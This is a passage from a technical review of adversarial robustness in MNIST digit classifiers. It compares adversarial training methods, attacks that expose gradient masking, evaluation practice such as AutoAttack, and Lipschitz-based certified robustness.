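| MMA | 99.27% | 73.02% | 11 | 487 |
| ATENT | 98.66% | 77.21% | 72 | 80 |

If the results are taken at face value, ATENT is the most robust method and MMA loses the least clean accuracy. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy from about 20% to between 73% and 77%, with a loss of clean accuracy that is usually below one percentage point. This overall effect agrees well with the other experiments. The ranking of the methods is much less certain, because the networks were not all tested in the same way.

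Jagatap and colleagues used published networks and results where they could. Both figures in the PGD row exactly match those the MMA developers published for their network trained at 2. The developers measured the 72.94% robust accuracy with 50 attacks of 100 steps each, a harder test than the one used for ATENT. The clean accuracy in the MMA row matches that of the developers' first network with a cap of 2, but that network's robust accuracy under their 50 attacks was 68.66%, not the 73.02% in that row. If it is the same network, the easier test raised its measured robust accuracy by more than four points, about as much as ATENT's lead over PGD training.

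The baseline is also uncertain. Jagatap and colleagues describe the MNIST network in one place as having three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and in another as a "LeNet5" with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They also say the ordinary network had seven layers. If it was larger, part of its lead in clean accuracy comes from its size. Compared with the MMA developers' ordinary LeNet, which reached 99.21% clean accuracy, the PGD-trained network classifies 45 fewer test digits correctly, the ATENT network 55 fewer, and the MMA network six more.

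The evidence for ATENT's lead has two further weaknesses. Jagatap and colleagues tracked robust accuracy on a validation set during training and reported the best accuracy they found, which tends to overstate the chosen network's robustness. They also ran a second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, under which ATENT scored 76.72% and MMA scored 72.72%, but they reported no results for PGD training or TRADES under that attack.

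TRADES misclassifies over 100 more clean digits than ATENT or PGD training, a difference well beyond the variation between runs. However, its balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on the weight λ, so one setting does not show how well the method can do.

Another ordinary method in the comparison, Entropy-SGD, looks for parameters that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. Its robust accuracy was 19.12%, no better than ordinary training, so making the network tolerate small changes to its weights did not make it more robust to small changes in its input.

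### Training settings and network size

Experiments with ℓ∞ attacks show more clearly how much the loss in clean accuracy depends on details of training, because three groups trained networks with the same layers at the same attack budget of 0.3.

| Experiment, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 99.2% | 98.8% | 89.3% |
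| *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* | 99.31% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| MMA developers' PGD network | 99.21% | 98.96% | 91.76% |

The loss in clean accuracy ranges from 0.25 to 1.94 percentage points, almost a factor of eight, although the networks and budgets are nominally identical. The network that lost the most clean accuracy was not the most robust of the three. Half-and-half training in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* restored clean accuracy to 99.17% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Losses of one or two points at a moderate budget are therefore weak evidence of how much loss the task itself requires.

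*Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* examines two of these settings more systematically. It tests LeNet-5 with 50 combinations of five ℓ∞ training budgets and ten shares of attacked images, from 10% to 100% of each batch. The test attack always has a budget of 0.3. As either setting increases, clean accuracy tends to fall and robust accuracy tends to rise, up to a point. When every training image is attacked and the training budget is 0.3 or more, robust accuracy also drops sharply.

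A search over the same two settings found the following combinations:

| Allowed clean loss | Share of images attacked | Training budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 86% | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 1.6 points | 49% | 0.22 | 98.01% | 92.7% |

The second network's robust accuracy is 0.7 points lower than the first's, and its clean accuracy is 0.6 points higher. Finding such settings takes a lot of compute, because each trial is a complete adversarial training run and the search methods needed about 50 trials to come close to their best results.

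These robust accuracies are probably too high. The ordinary network in the study still labelled 17.6% of attacked digits correctly at a budget of 0.3, while the other two ordinary networks tested with PGD at that budget scored zero. The second combination in the table trained at 0.22 and scored 92.7% at 0.3, but the MMA developers' network trained at 0.2 scored 0.8% there. Mixing in clean images is unlikely to explain the 92-point gap. The study's ordinary network also has a clean accuracy of 99.8%, higher than any other network of this type in these experiments, which would exaggerate the losses measured against it. Clean accuracy falls as training puts more weight on attacks, which agrees with the other results, but the individual numbers may be unreliable.

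The fall in robust accuracy at the strongest settings may come from the size of the network, as *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* suggests. Mądry and colleagues had tested the effect of size directly, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their smallest network had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 kernels and a fully connected layer of 64 units, or about 13,500 parameters with 5 by 5 kernels. They repeatedly doubled the size of all three layers. Four doublings give the usual network, which has about 240 times as many parameters.

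Networks of each size were trained on clean digits, on one-step attacks and on PGD attacks. The smallest networks easily learned to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Such a classifier is useless, but no attack can change its answer, so its clean and robust accuracies are equal. A failed run in the MMA paper at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.45 looks like the same collapse. It scored 11.35% both with and without attacks, which is the share of ones among the test digits.

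The loss function explains why training can settle on a network that ignores the image and gives each digit a probability of about one tenth. Such a network has a loss of about −ln 0.1, or 2.3, on every image, however the attacker alters it. Suppose another small network reads clean digits well, but an attack can lower the probability of the correct digit to 1%, which gives a worst-case loss of 4.6. The first network is better under the basic adversarial training objective, which counts only the worst case. A larger network can reach a lower worst-case loss than either by bending its decision boundary around the ball of allowed perturbations at each training image.

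The loss on attacked training images fell steadily as Mądry and colleagues made the network wider. Extra width also helped networks trained on clean digits alone, but only against one-step attacks and mostly at small budgets. One-step training at the full budget of 0.3 failed to protect against PGD and lowered clean accuracy, because the networks had adapted to the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step attack produced.

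Some of the clean accuracy that a LeNet-style network loses could therefore be due to its limited size. But the experiment used ℓ∞ attacks, and it doesn't show how wide a network must be to avoid the loss under ℓ2 training at a budget of 2.

### The number of training images

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports that adversarial training improves clean accuracy on MNIST when there are few training images. The paper plots clean accuracy against training set size for several ℓ2 budgets. The adversarially trained networks' advantage over the ordinary network shrinks as the training set grows, and eventually the ordinary network is more accurate.

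Part of the explanation is familiar from LeCun and colleagues' experiment with distorted digits. From altered copies of the training images, the network learns which changes leave a digit's label the same. Attacked copies also provide this information, and they are the copies on which the network currently does worst. The extra information is valuable when there are only a few examples of each digit, but a set of 60,000 images already contains most of it.

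Adversarial training also reduces a network's reliance on chance correlations in the training set. A pixel unrelated to the label still typically has a correlation with it of about 1/√N in a sample of N images, which is 0.03 for 1,000 images and 0.004 for 60,000. Ordinary training can combine many of these correlations to fit the training images, but they do not help classify new ones. An attacker can easily reverse their combined effect by changing each pixel slightly, so adversarial training lowers the weight on them.

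A small experiment tested a linear classifier on telling fives from sevens, with ℓ∞ attacks at a budget of 0.2. After ordinary training, the classifier labelled 98.4% of the training digits correctly but only 92.1% of the test digits, and it gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training removed the weight from every pixel whose correlation was below a threshold, and cut the sum of the absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7. The published test accuracies for the adversarially trained classifier are 70.05% on clean digits and 74.65% under attack. These can't both be right, because an attacker may always leave an image unaltered, so accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy.

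The same threshold can hurt clean accuracy when there is plenty of training data. With a large training set, an ordinary network can separate weak but real correlations from accidental ones and use the real ones to classify difficult digits. Adversarial training discards them because an attacker could reverse them just as easily. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* proves that, in a simplified model, a similar conflict between robustness and accuracy can persist even with unlimited data.

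On the full MNIST set, small budgets may still help a little. In both groups' experiments, training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 or 1, or at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in all eight comparisons, including those with the half-and-half and gradual versions. Shaham and colleagues' one-step ℓ2 training also classified 19 more digits correctly than ordinary training. However, the eight comparisons share only two ordinary networks, so an unlucky run of either would make several adversarially trained networks look better at once.

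### Newer experiments

Two papers from 2026 revisit small networks of this kind, but neither covers PGD training of a LeNet-style network on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget near 2. They don't change the earlier figures, but they help interpret them.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 fully connected networks, each with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on only 1,000 MNIST images. Three networks trained on clean digits. Each of the other 45 trained on digits perturbed by one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets, with three random starts for each combination. One of the attacks was the single ℓ2 step that Shaham and colleagues had used.

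Clean accuracy stayed stable in most of these networks, except those trained on the attack that moves every pixel by the full budget, where training became unstable at large budgets. The lack of a general loss in clean accuracy fits the earlier finding for small training sets. However, the test set had only 2,000 images. At a clean accuracy of 95%, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, so a loss like the 0.45 points at a budget of 2 could easily go unnoticed.

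Ismalej and colleagues also show that testing each network only on the attack it trained with can be misleading. Two of their attacks use an ℓ∞ budget. The first moves every pixel by the full amount, while the second scales the gradient so that only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves that far. At the same budget, the first lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 23.2 points and the second by only 5.5. Networks trained on the second attack therefore seemed the most robust when tested on it. But against the first attack at the largest budget, they lost 72 points, compared with 33 for networks trained on the first attack.

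The researchers then measured how far an attack moves an image's representation, the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. Of the three adversarially trained groups, the one with the best score on its own attack had representations that moved the most. Representations in all 45 adversarially trained networks still moved less than those in ordinary networks under the same attack. The measure does not replace robust accuracy, since a representation can move far without the label changing.

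In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained LeNet-5 with ordinary and adversarial training and tested it under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Their greyscale datasets resemble MNIST in format: FashionMNIST shows clothing, KMNIST shows Japanese characters, and QMNIST is a reconstruction of MNIST from the NIST scans. For their image-by-image comparison on FashionMNIST, they trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031), a tenth of the usual MNIST budget. Perturbations within this budget have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.88, which is in the range where MNIST networks lose no measurable clean accuracy from adversarial training.

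A kernel machine is a different kind of classifier. It compares an input with each training image and adds up the similarities, using a learned weight for each image. Without adversarial training, kernel machines were more robust than ordinary neural networks, in some cases by 40 percentage points, at nearly the same clean accuracy. On some datasets they came close to adversarially trained networks, though not at every training budget.

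Yadav and colleagues also estimated margins for 388 FashionMNIST images that all of their classifiers labelled correctly. For the median image, fooling the kernel machine trained with the logistic loss took a larger ℓ∞ perturbation than fooling the adversarially trained LeNet-5. At small budgets, then, another type of classifier trained only on clean images can provide some of the robustness that a LeNet-style network gains from adversarial training.

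## How stronger attacks change the measured robustness

Most of the robust accuracies given so far were measured with PGD. They are only upper bounds, because another attack might find perturbations that PGD missed. Stronger attacks make little difference on some MNIST networks, but on one widely studied network they reduced the robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2 from about 80% to almost zero.

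### A network that seemed to resist ℓ2 attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, then tested it against ℓ2 attacks. Under PGD, it kept fairly high accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. They published the trained network, so other groups could attack it directly.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tried eleven ℓ2 attacks, ten of which apply to this network. At a budget of 1.5, the network labelled 94% of the digits correctly under perturbations made for a different network and 88% under PGD, but only 37% under the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack uses the predicted label and no gradients. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original digit in small steps, keeping the label wrong.

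When Schott and colleagues used the most successful attack for each digit, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 35%. The median perturbation needed to cause a misclassification had length 1.4, whereas the PGD experiment by Mądry and colleagues had put the median above 5. For an ordinary network, the median was 1.1.

### Searching for the shortest perturbation

PGD searches for the perturbation with the highest loss within a fixed budget ε, so it has to run again for each budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest perturbation that changes each digit's label. One run is enough to measure robust accuracy at every ε, because the measured accuracy is the share of digits for which the perturbation found is longer than ε.

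Many of these attacks work with the network's scores instead of its loss. Let f_c be the score of the correct digit and f_w the score of a wrong one. If the scores changed linearly with the pixels, the boundary between the two digits would lie at a distance of

d = |f_w(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_w(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂.

With scores of 5 and 8 and a gradient difference of length 2, the estimate is 1.5. Four well-known attacks search for the boundary in different ways:

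- DeepFool steps to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. It then stops, even if a shorter perturbation exists.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + k·max(0, lead), where the lead is the correct digit's score minus the highest wrong score. A large k favours changing the label and a small k favours a short perturbation, so the attack tries many values of k.
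- Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) uses the gradient only to turn the perturbation. It shortens the perturbation slightly whenever the label is wrong and lengthens it whenever the label is right.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) also steps to the estimated boundary, but aims for a point slightly closer to the original digit than DeepFool's. When the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues, which brings it closer to the digit along the boundary.

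*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* uses a fifth approach. A network of ReLUs and max pooling divides the space of images into regions within which its scores are exactly linear. Finding the nearest point on the decision boundary inside one region is a standard optimisation problem with a single solution, but there are far too many regions to check them all.

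The attack starts from training images of five other digits and moves each one in a straight line toward the target image, stopping just before the label becomes correct. It then solves the problem in up to 500 regions near each starting point, continuing from the shortest perturbation found so far.

The table shows how Mądry and colleagues' network performed on the first 500 test digits. The FAB results come from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, which used the same network. The last column gives an ordinary network's lowest accuracy under any attack in the two papers.

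| ℓ2 budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Linear-region attack | FAB, 100 starts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2, the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks is no more robust than the ordinary one. It is more robust at a budget of 1, but the advantage is much smaller than the one measured with PGD. Running PGD from 10,000 starting points gives a more accurate estimate, but it still overstates robust accuracy by more than 50 percentage points at a budget of 2.

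Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the published network for increasing numbers of iterations, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The network's accuracy fell from 91.7% after 100 iterations to 51.5% after 1,000, 16.0% after 10,000 and 7.6% after a million. An ordinary network's accuracy was already down to 0.05% after 1,000. For one image of a zero, the attack found a perturbation of length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and one of length 2.1 after 10,000, both of which made the network classify it as a five.

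The same attack with the same number of iterations can give very different results. With 100,000 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack at a budget of 3, Qian and Wegman measured a robustness of 9.8%, while the linear-region paper reported 46.8%. Sampling error on 500 images is only about two points, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the settings of the search over k.

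### Why PGD failed on this network

The published network exhibits gradient masking, meaning that an attack following its gradients stalls or moves in the wrong direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer mostly applied thresholds to pixel values.

Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 0.3) for a pixel of value x. A black pixel gives zero even after an ℓ∞ attacker adds the full 0.3, so thresholding defends well against the attack used in training. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, which is above the 0.3 threshold. But small changes to a black pixel don't affect the unit's output, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and PGD gets no signal to brighten it.

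Random starting points help little, because a perturbation of length 2 spread over all 784 pixels changes each by only about 0.07, which leaves almost every black pixel below the threshold. The more successful attacks avoid this limitation. The Boundary Attack and the linear-region attack start from images that the network already misclassifies, in which many pixels are past the threshold. FAB may step far outside the budget before returning. DeepFool can also leave the budget but never returns, which probably explains why its perturbations on this network are so long.

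An experiment by Schott and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a network on digits whose pixels they had rounded to black or white, and rounded the test images in the same way. Without any adversarial training, this network labelled 64% of digits correctly under all their ℓ∞ attacks at a budget of 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network and none for an ordinary network without rounding. Under ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 1.5, the network with rounding scored 3%, lower than the ordinary network's 8%. Thresholding can therefore provide much of the ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST without providing any against ℓ2 attacks.

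Gradient masking can also come from the loss. If the correct digit's score is 5 higher than that of a single competing digit, the network gives the competing digit a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying every score by 30 leaves all labels unchanged but raises the difference to 150, which lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁶⁵. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero too. PGD normally rescales small gradients, but it cannot rescale zero. FAB is unaffected because the numerator and denominator of its distance estimate both grow by a factor of 30.

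The FAB paper demonstrates this on a published defence for CIFAR-10 colour photographs. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 left the network's accuracy at 90.2%. After the researchers divided all the network's scores by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3%.

### How far ℓ2-trained networks fall

Masked gradients once made ℓ∞ training look like a better defence against ℓ2 attacks than ℓ2 training. Qian and Wegman wanted to compare their networks with the most ℓ2-robust network available. They chose the one that Mądry and colleagues had trained on ℓ∞ attacks, because *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* had reported lower ℓ2 robustness for networks trained on ℓ2 attacks.

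The same mistake appears in the FAB paper's average lengths of successful perturbations. The paper tested an ℓ2-trained network alongside the other two.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Linear-region attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |

ℓ2 training more than doubles the average perturbation that FAB finds, while ℓ∞ training lengthens it by only 12%. Measurements with DeepFool instead make ℓ∞ training look like the best defence against ℓ2 attacks. PGD from a single start also gives the wrong order at a budget of 2, with robust accuracies of 77.8% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 68.8% for the ℓ2-trained one.

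The ℓ2-trained network had trained on 40-step PGD attacks with a budget of 2. Its robust accuracy falls far less under stronger attacks:

| ℓ2 budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 100 starts | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | 83.4% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 70.6% | 79.0% |
| 2.5 | 45.6% | 37.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% | 67.4% |
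| 3 | 17.4% | 10.2% | 11.0% | 17.2% | 54.2% |

At the training budget, the strongest attack in the table gives a robust accuracy only about one point lower than a single PGD run does. The linear-region paper ran PGD from 10,000 starting points on the same network and measured 67.2% accuracy. Extra starting points matter more above the training budget, and at a budget of 3, using 100 starting points cuts the measured accuracy by two fifths.

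Thresholding probably helps a network less during ℓ2 training, because an attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, and no threshold can stop that. The training attack also finds such perturbations more easily when the first layer responds smoothly, so the network learns to resist them rather than just hide them from the attack.

Other groups measured robust accuracies of about 73% for PGD training at a budget of 2. Stronger attacks are unlikely to lower these figures much, but they could lower them by a point or two, enough to change the ranking of methods with similar results. The drop may be larger for methods that flatten the loss more than PGD training does. For example, Ding and colleagues found that PGD attacks worked poorly against models trained with their MMA method when they left out the clean term.

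A second test with the Carlini–Wagner attack adds little evidence that a network is robust. On the ℓ2-trained network, this attack was weaker than a single PGD run at budgets of 1.5 to 2.5. Jagatap and colleagues used it as their second attack on ATENT and MMA, so the small drops in measured robustness they found don't rule out larger drops under other attacks.

The stronger attacks also support the suspicion that *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used a weak attack at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, where its ordinary network kept a robust accuracy of 46%. Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, FAB and the linear-region attack all reduced the robust accuracy of a similar network to zero at that budget. The paper's 64% for its adversarially trained network may also be too high.

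### A classifier built from generative models

Schott and colleagues also proposed a classifier that gains ℓ2 robustness without adversarial training. It has ten generative models, one for each digit. Each model is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and it learns from training images of its own digit only. To label an image x, the classifier finds how well each model can reproduce it. Leaving out constants, the score for digit c is

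max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ],

where σ is a fixed scale and the penalty is larger for unusual values of z. The search tries 8,000 random values of z for each digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This design limits how much a short perturbation can change the scores. Suppose the correct digit's model can produce an image at distance 3 from x, and no other digit's model can produce one closer than 6. A perturbation of length ε changes each distance by at most ε, so, ignoring the penalty, the correct digit keeps the highest score as long as 3 + ε < 6 − ε, or ε < 1.5. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 over the test set. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best reconstruction for every digit.

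| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 budget 1.5 | Median ℓ2 distance | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 1.1 | 0% |
| Network trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 98.8% | 35% | 1.4 | 88% |
| Generative classifier | 99.0% | 80% | 2.3 | 8% |
| Generative classifier with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 1.3 | 77% |

The generative classifier misclassifies about ten more clean digits than the ordinary network but is far more robust to ℓ2 attacks. Rounding the pixels makes it robust to ℓ∞ attacks but halves its ℓ2 robustness.

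Schott and colleagues didn't compare their generative design with a network trained on ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2-trained network in the FAB paper scored at least as well, with 83.4% accuracy at a budget of 1.5. Interpolating between its results at 2 and 2.5 gives a median distance of about 2.3, similar to the generative design's. The two evaluations used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the generative design does about as well as ℓ2 adversarial training on MNIST, and not clearly better.

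The classifier is also harder to attack, because its search over z prevents attackers from calculating the gradient exactly. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack that gradually blends the image with a rival digit's best reconstruction. At a budget of 1.5, the classifier still got 85% of digits right under that attack alone and 80% under all the attacks together.

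### Attacks in a different norm

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) argued in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks only appear robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks because of gradient masking. The ℓ1 norm sums the absolute pixel changes, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 5 can turn five black pixels white. Results from the strongest attacks in the FAB paper support their argument and also show how robust ℓ2-trained networks are to attacks in other norms.

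| Attack and budget | Network trained on ℓ2 attacks | Network trained on ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 2 | 67.6% | 0.2% |
| ℓ1, 5 | 89.8% | 17.6% |
| ℓ1, 12.5 | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 90.2% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.2 | 24.4% | 93.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.25 | 0.8% | 91.1% |

Training on ℓ2 attacks protects considerably against ℓ1 attacks and somewhat against small ℓ∞ attacks. Training on ℓ∞ attacks gives little protection against other attacks, and can even make a network more vulnerable to attacks that change only a few pixels. When Schott and colleagues let the attacker change 12 pixels by any amount, the ℓ∞-trained network misclassified every digit, while an ordinary network classified 19% correctly.

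Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against several norms at once, using either the most damaging attack on each image or all the attacks together. These networks gain some robustness in every norm, but are less robust in each than a network trained for that norm alone. On MNIST, defending against small changes to many pixels partly conflicts with defending against large changes to a few. Thresholding the pixel values stops the small changes, but makes the large ones hard for gradient-based training to find.

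### How researchers evaluate robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a common benchmark, ranks robust image classifiers using AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes a version of FAB. Combining different attacks guards against the failure of any one of them. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this is still not enough, because the ranking uses a single budget and doesn't show how much further other attacks would reduce accuracy.

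Testing at a single attack budget can be misleading because robustness falls at different rates in different networks as the budget grows. For example, Ding and colleagues' MNIST network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2 is more robust than their network trained at 4 when the attack budget is 2, but much less robust when it is 3.

Scionis and colleagues found the same problem in larger classifiers. When they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. In one pair that switched order, one network had been trained against three norms at once and the other only against ℓ∞ attacks.

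They recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, measured with minimum-norm attacks. To judge an attack, they first run a large pool of attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. They then calculate

index = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_pool),

where A₀ is the area under a flat line at the clean accuracy, and the other two terms are the areas under the curves measured by the attack and by the whole pool. The areas run from a budget of zero to the point where the pool's curve reaches zero. An attack that lowers accuracy as much as the whole pool does at every budget has an index of 100%.

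This index clearly separates the two kinds of training when applied roughly to the MNIST results in the FAB paper. PGD with 100 starting points would score only about 37% on the ℓ∞-trained network, but over 99% on the ℓ2-trained one for budgets up to 3. The calculation interpolates linearly between the few published budgets, so the 37% figure could be off by several points.

Scionis and colleagues use the index to choose combinations of attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack raises the average index most per query. It selects three of the six attacks in the ℓ2 pool, which includes DDN. One of the three is a new version of PGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure.

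They chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, all trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With ℓ2 attacks, a combination using 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries for a single budget. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack scored 93.7% and the combination scored 96.7%, or 98.4% with 12,000 queries.

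Part of AutoAttack's disadvantage may come from how Scionis and colleagues reconstructed its curve. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so they ran it at ten budgets for each network and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, the attack looks weaker than it is. The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. A score of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better, and a new attack could still lower the curve.

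Stronger evaluation is practical for a network the size of LeNet. In the FAB paper, running FAB with ten starting points on 1,000 MNIST digits took 161 seconds and gave results for every perturbation budget. PGD with 100 starting points took 3,825 seconds for five budgets. At the same speed, FAB would take less than half an hour on all 10,000 test digits.

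## Robustness that can be proved

An attack can show that a digit is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is safe. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a digit without a certificate may still be safe. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack may miss a perturbation that changes the label.

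Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, trained an MNIST network five times and reached an average certified accuracy of 56.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Under PGD at the same budget, average accuracy was 86.4%. In a typical run, about 5,640 of the 10,000 test digits are provably safe, and about 1,360 are definitely not safe. The status of the other 3,000 is unknown because PGD did not find a successful attack on them, but the certificate does not rule one out.

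### From a lead to a safe distance

Many ℓ2 certificates rely on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the image. They compare this constant with the gap between the two highest class scores.

Suppose each digit's score, taken alone, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A perturbation of length ε can then lower the top score by at most ε and raise any other score by at most ε. This shrinks the top score's lead over the next highest by at most 2ε, so the predicted label cannot change if ε is less than half the original lead.

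A stricter condition is that the whole map from the image to the vector of ten scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε then changes that vector by at most ε in ℓ2 length. If the top score falls by a and a rival rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ ε². The top score's lead over that rival shrinks by a + b, which is at most √2ε, reached when a = b = ε/√2. The label therefore cannot change under any perturbation shorter than the top score's lead over the runner-up divided by √2.

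With a lead of 4, the safe distance is 2 under the first condition and 2.83 under the second. If the constant is L instead of 1, both distances are divided by L. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) uses half the lead even when the constant applies to the whole map, which is valid but gives a distance 29% shorter than the one that can be proved.

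The second condition allows a larger radius for the same lead but makes large leads harder to reach. Ten scores that each have a constant of 1 can form a map with a constant as high as √10. Qian and Wegman therefore recommend treating each score as the output of its own network, where the networks share all layers but the last.

### Why ordinary networks have no useful certificate

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is impractical for all but very small networks, so most proofs use an upper bound, the product of the constants of its layers. If four layers each have a constant of 4, the bound is 256, and even a lead of 20 guarantees a safe distance of only 20/(256√2), or about 0.055. An adversarially trained network may be far more robust than this method can prove.

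A large lead does not by itself make a network robust. When Qian and Wegman trained a network without limiting its weights, its average lead was 68.3, yet an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3 made it misclassify every digit. With the weights limited, the average lead was only 2.8, but it guaranteed an average safe distance of 1.4.

Lipschitz-margin training, a method by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, trains an ordinary architecture to give the correct score the lead that a proof of robustness requires. At each step it computes an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant and adds √2Lε to every wrong score before calculating the loss, so the loss is low only if the correct score leads by more than that amount. Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki (2018), in *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples*, found this penalty too heavy for budgets of 0.5 or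 more, even on MNIST. They added it only to the highest wrong score. At a budget of 1, the average lead then reached the required size after about five passes through the training data, compared with about 35 for the original method.

An average lead above the threshold doesn't mean every digit is provably robust, and Ono and colleagues give no certified accuracies. They plot accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack of only 100 iterations, which is weak evidence of robustness. The networks they trained for budgets of 2 and 10 did not reach those levels of robustness.

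### Building every layer with a constant of 1

Qian and Wegman train L2-nonexpansive networks, in which no layer increases the distance between two inputs. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W meets this condition if W's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at most 1. During training they divide W by √b, where b is an upper bound on the square of that value. To find b, they add up the absolute values in each row of WᵀW and take the largest sum, do the same for WWᵀ, and keep the smaller result.

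Convolutions need a further correction. A 5 by 5 kernel that moves one pixel at a time uses each input value in up to 25 positions, which can make the combined input √25 = 5 times as long, so Qian and Wegman divide by 5. The two corrections together guarantee a constant of at most 1, but the real constant may be well below 1, which would make the leads smaller than necessary.

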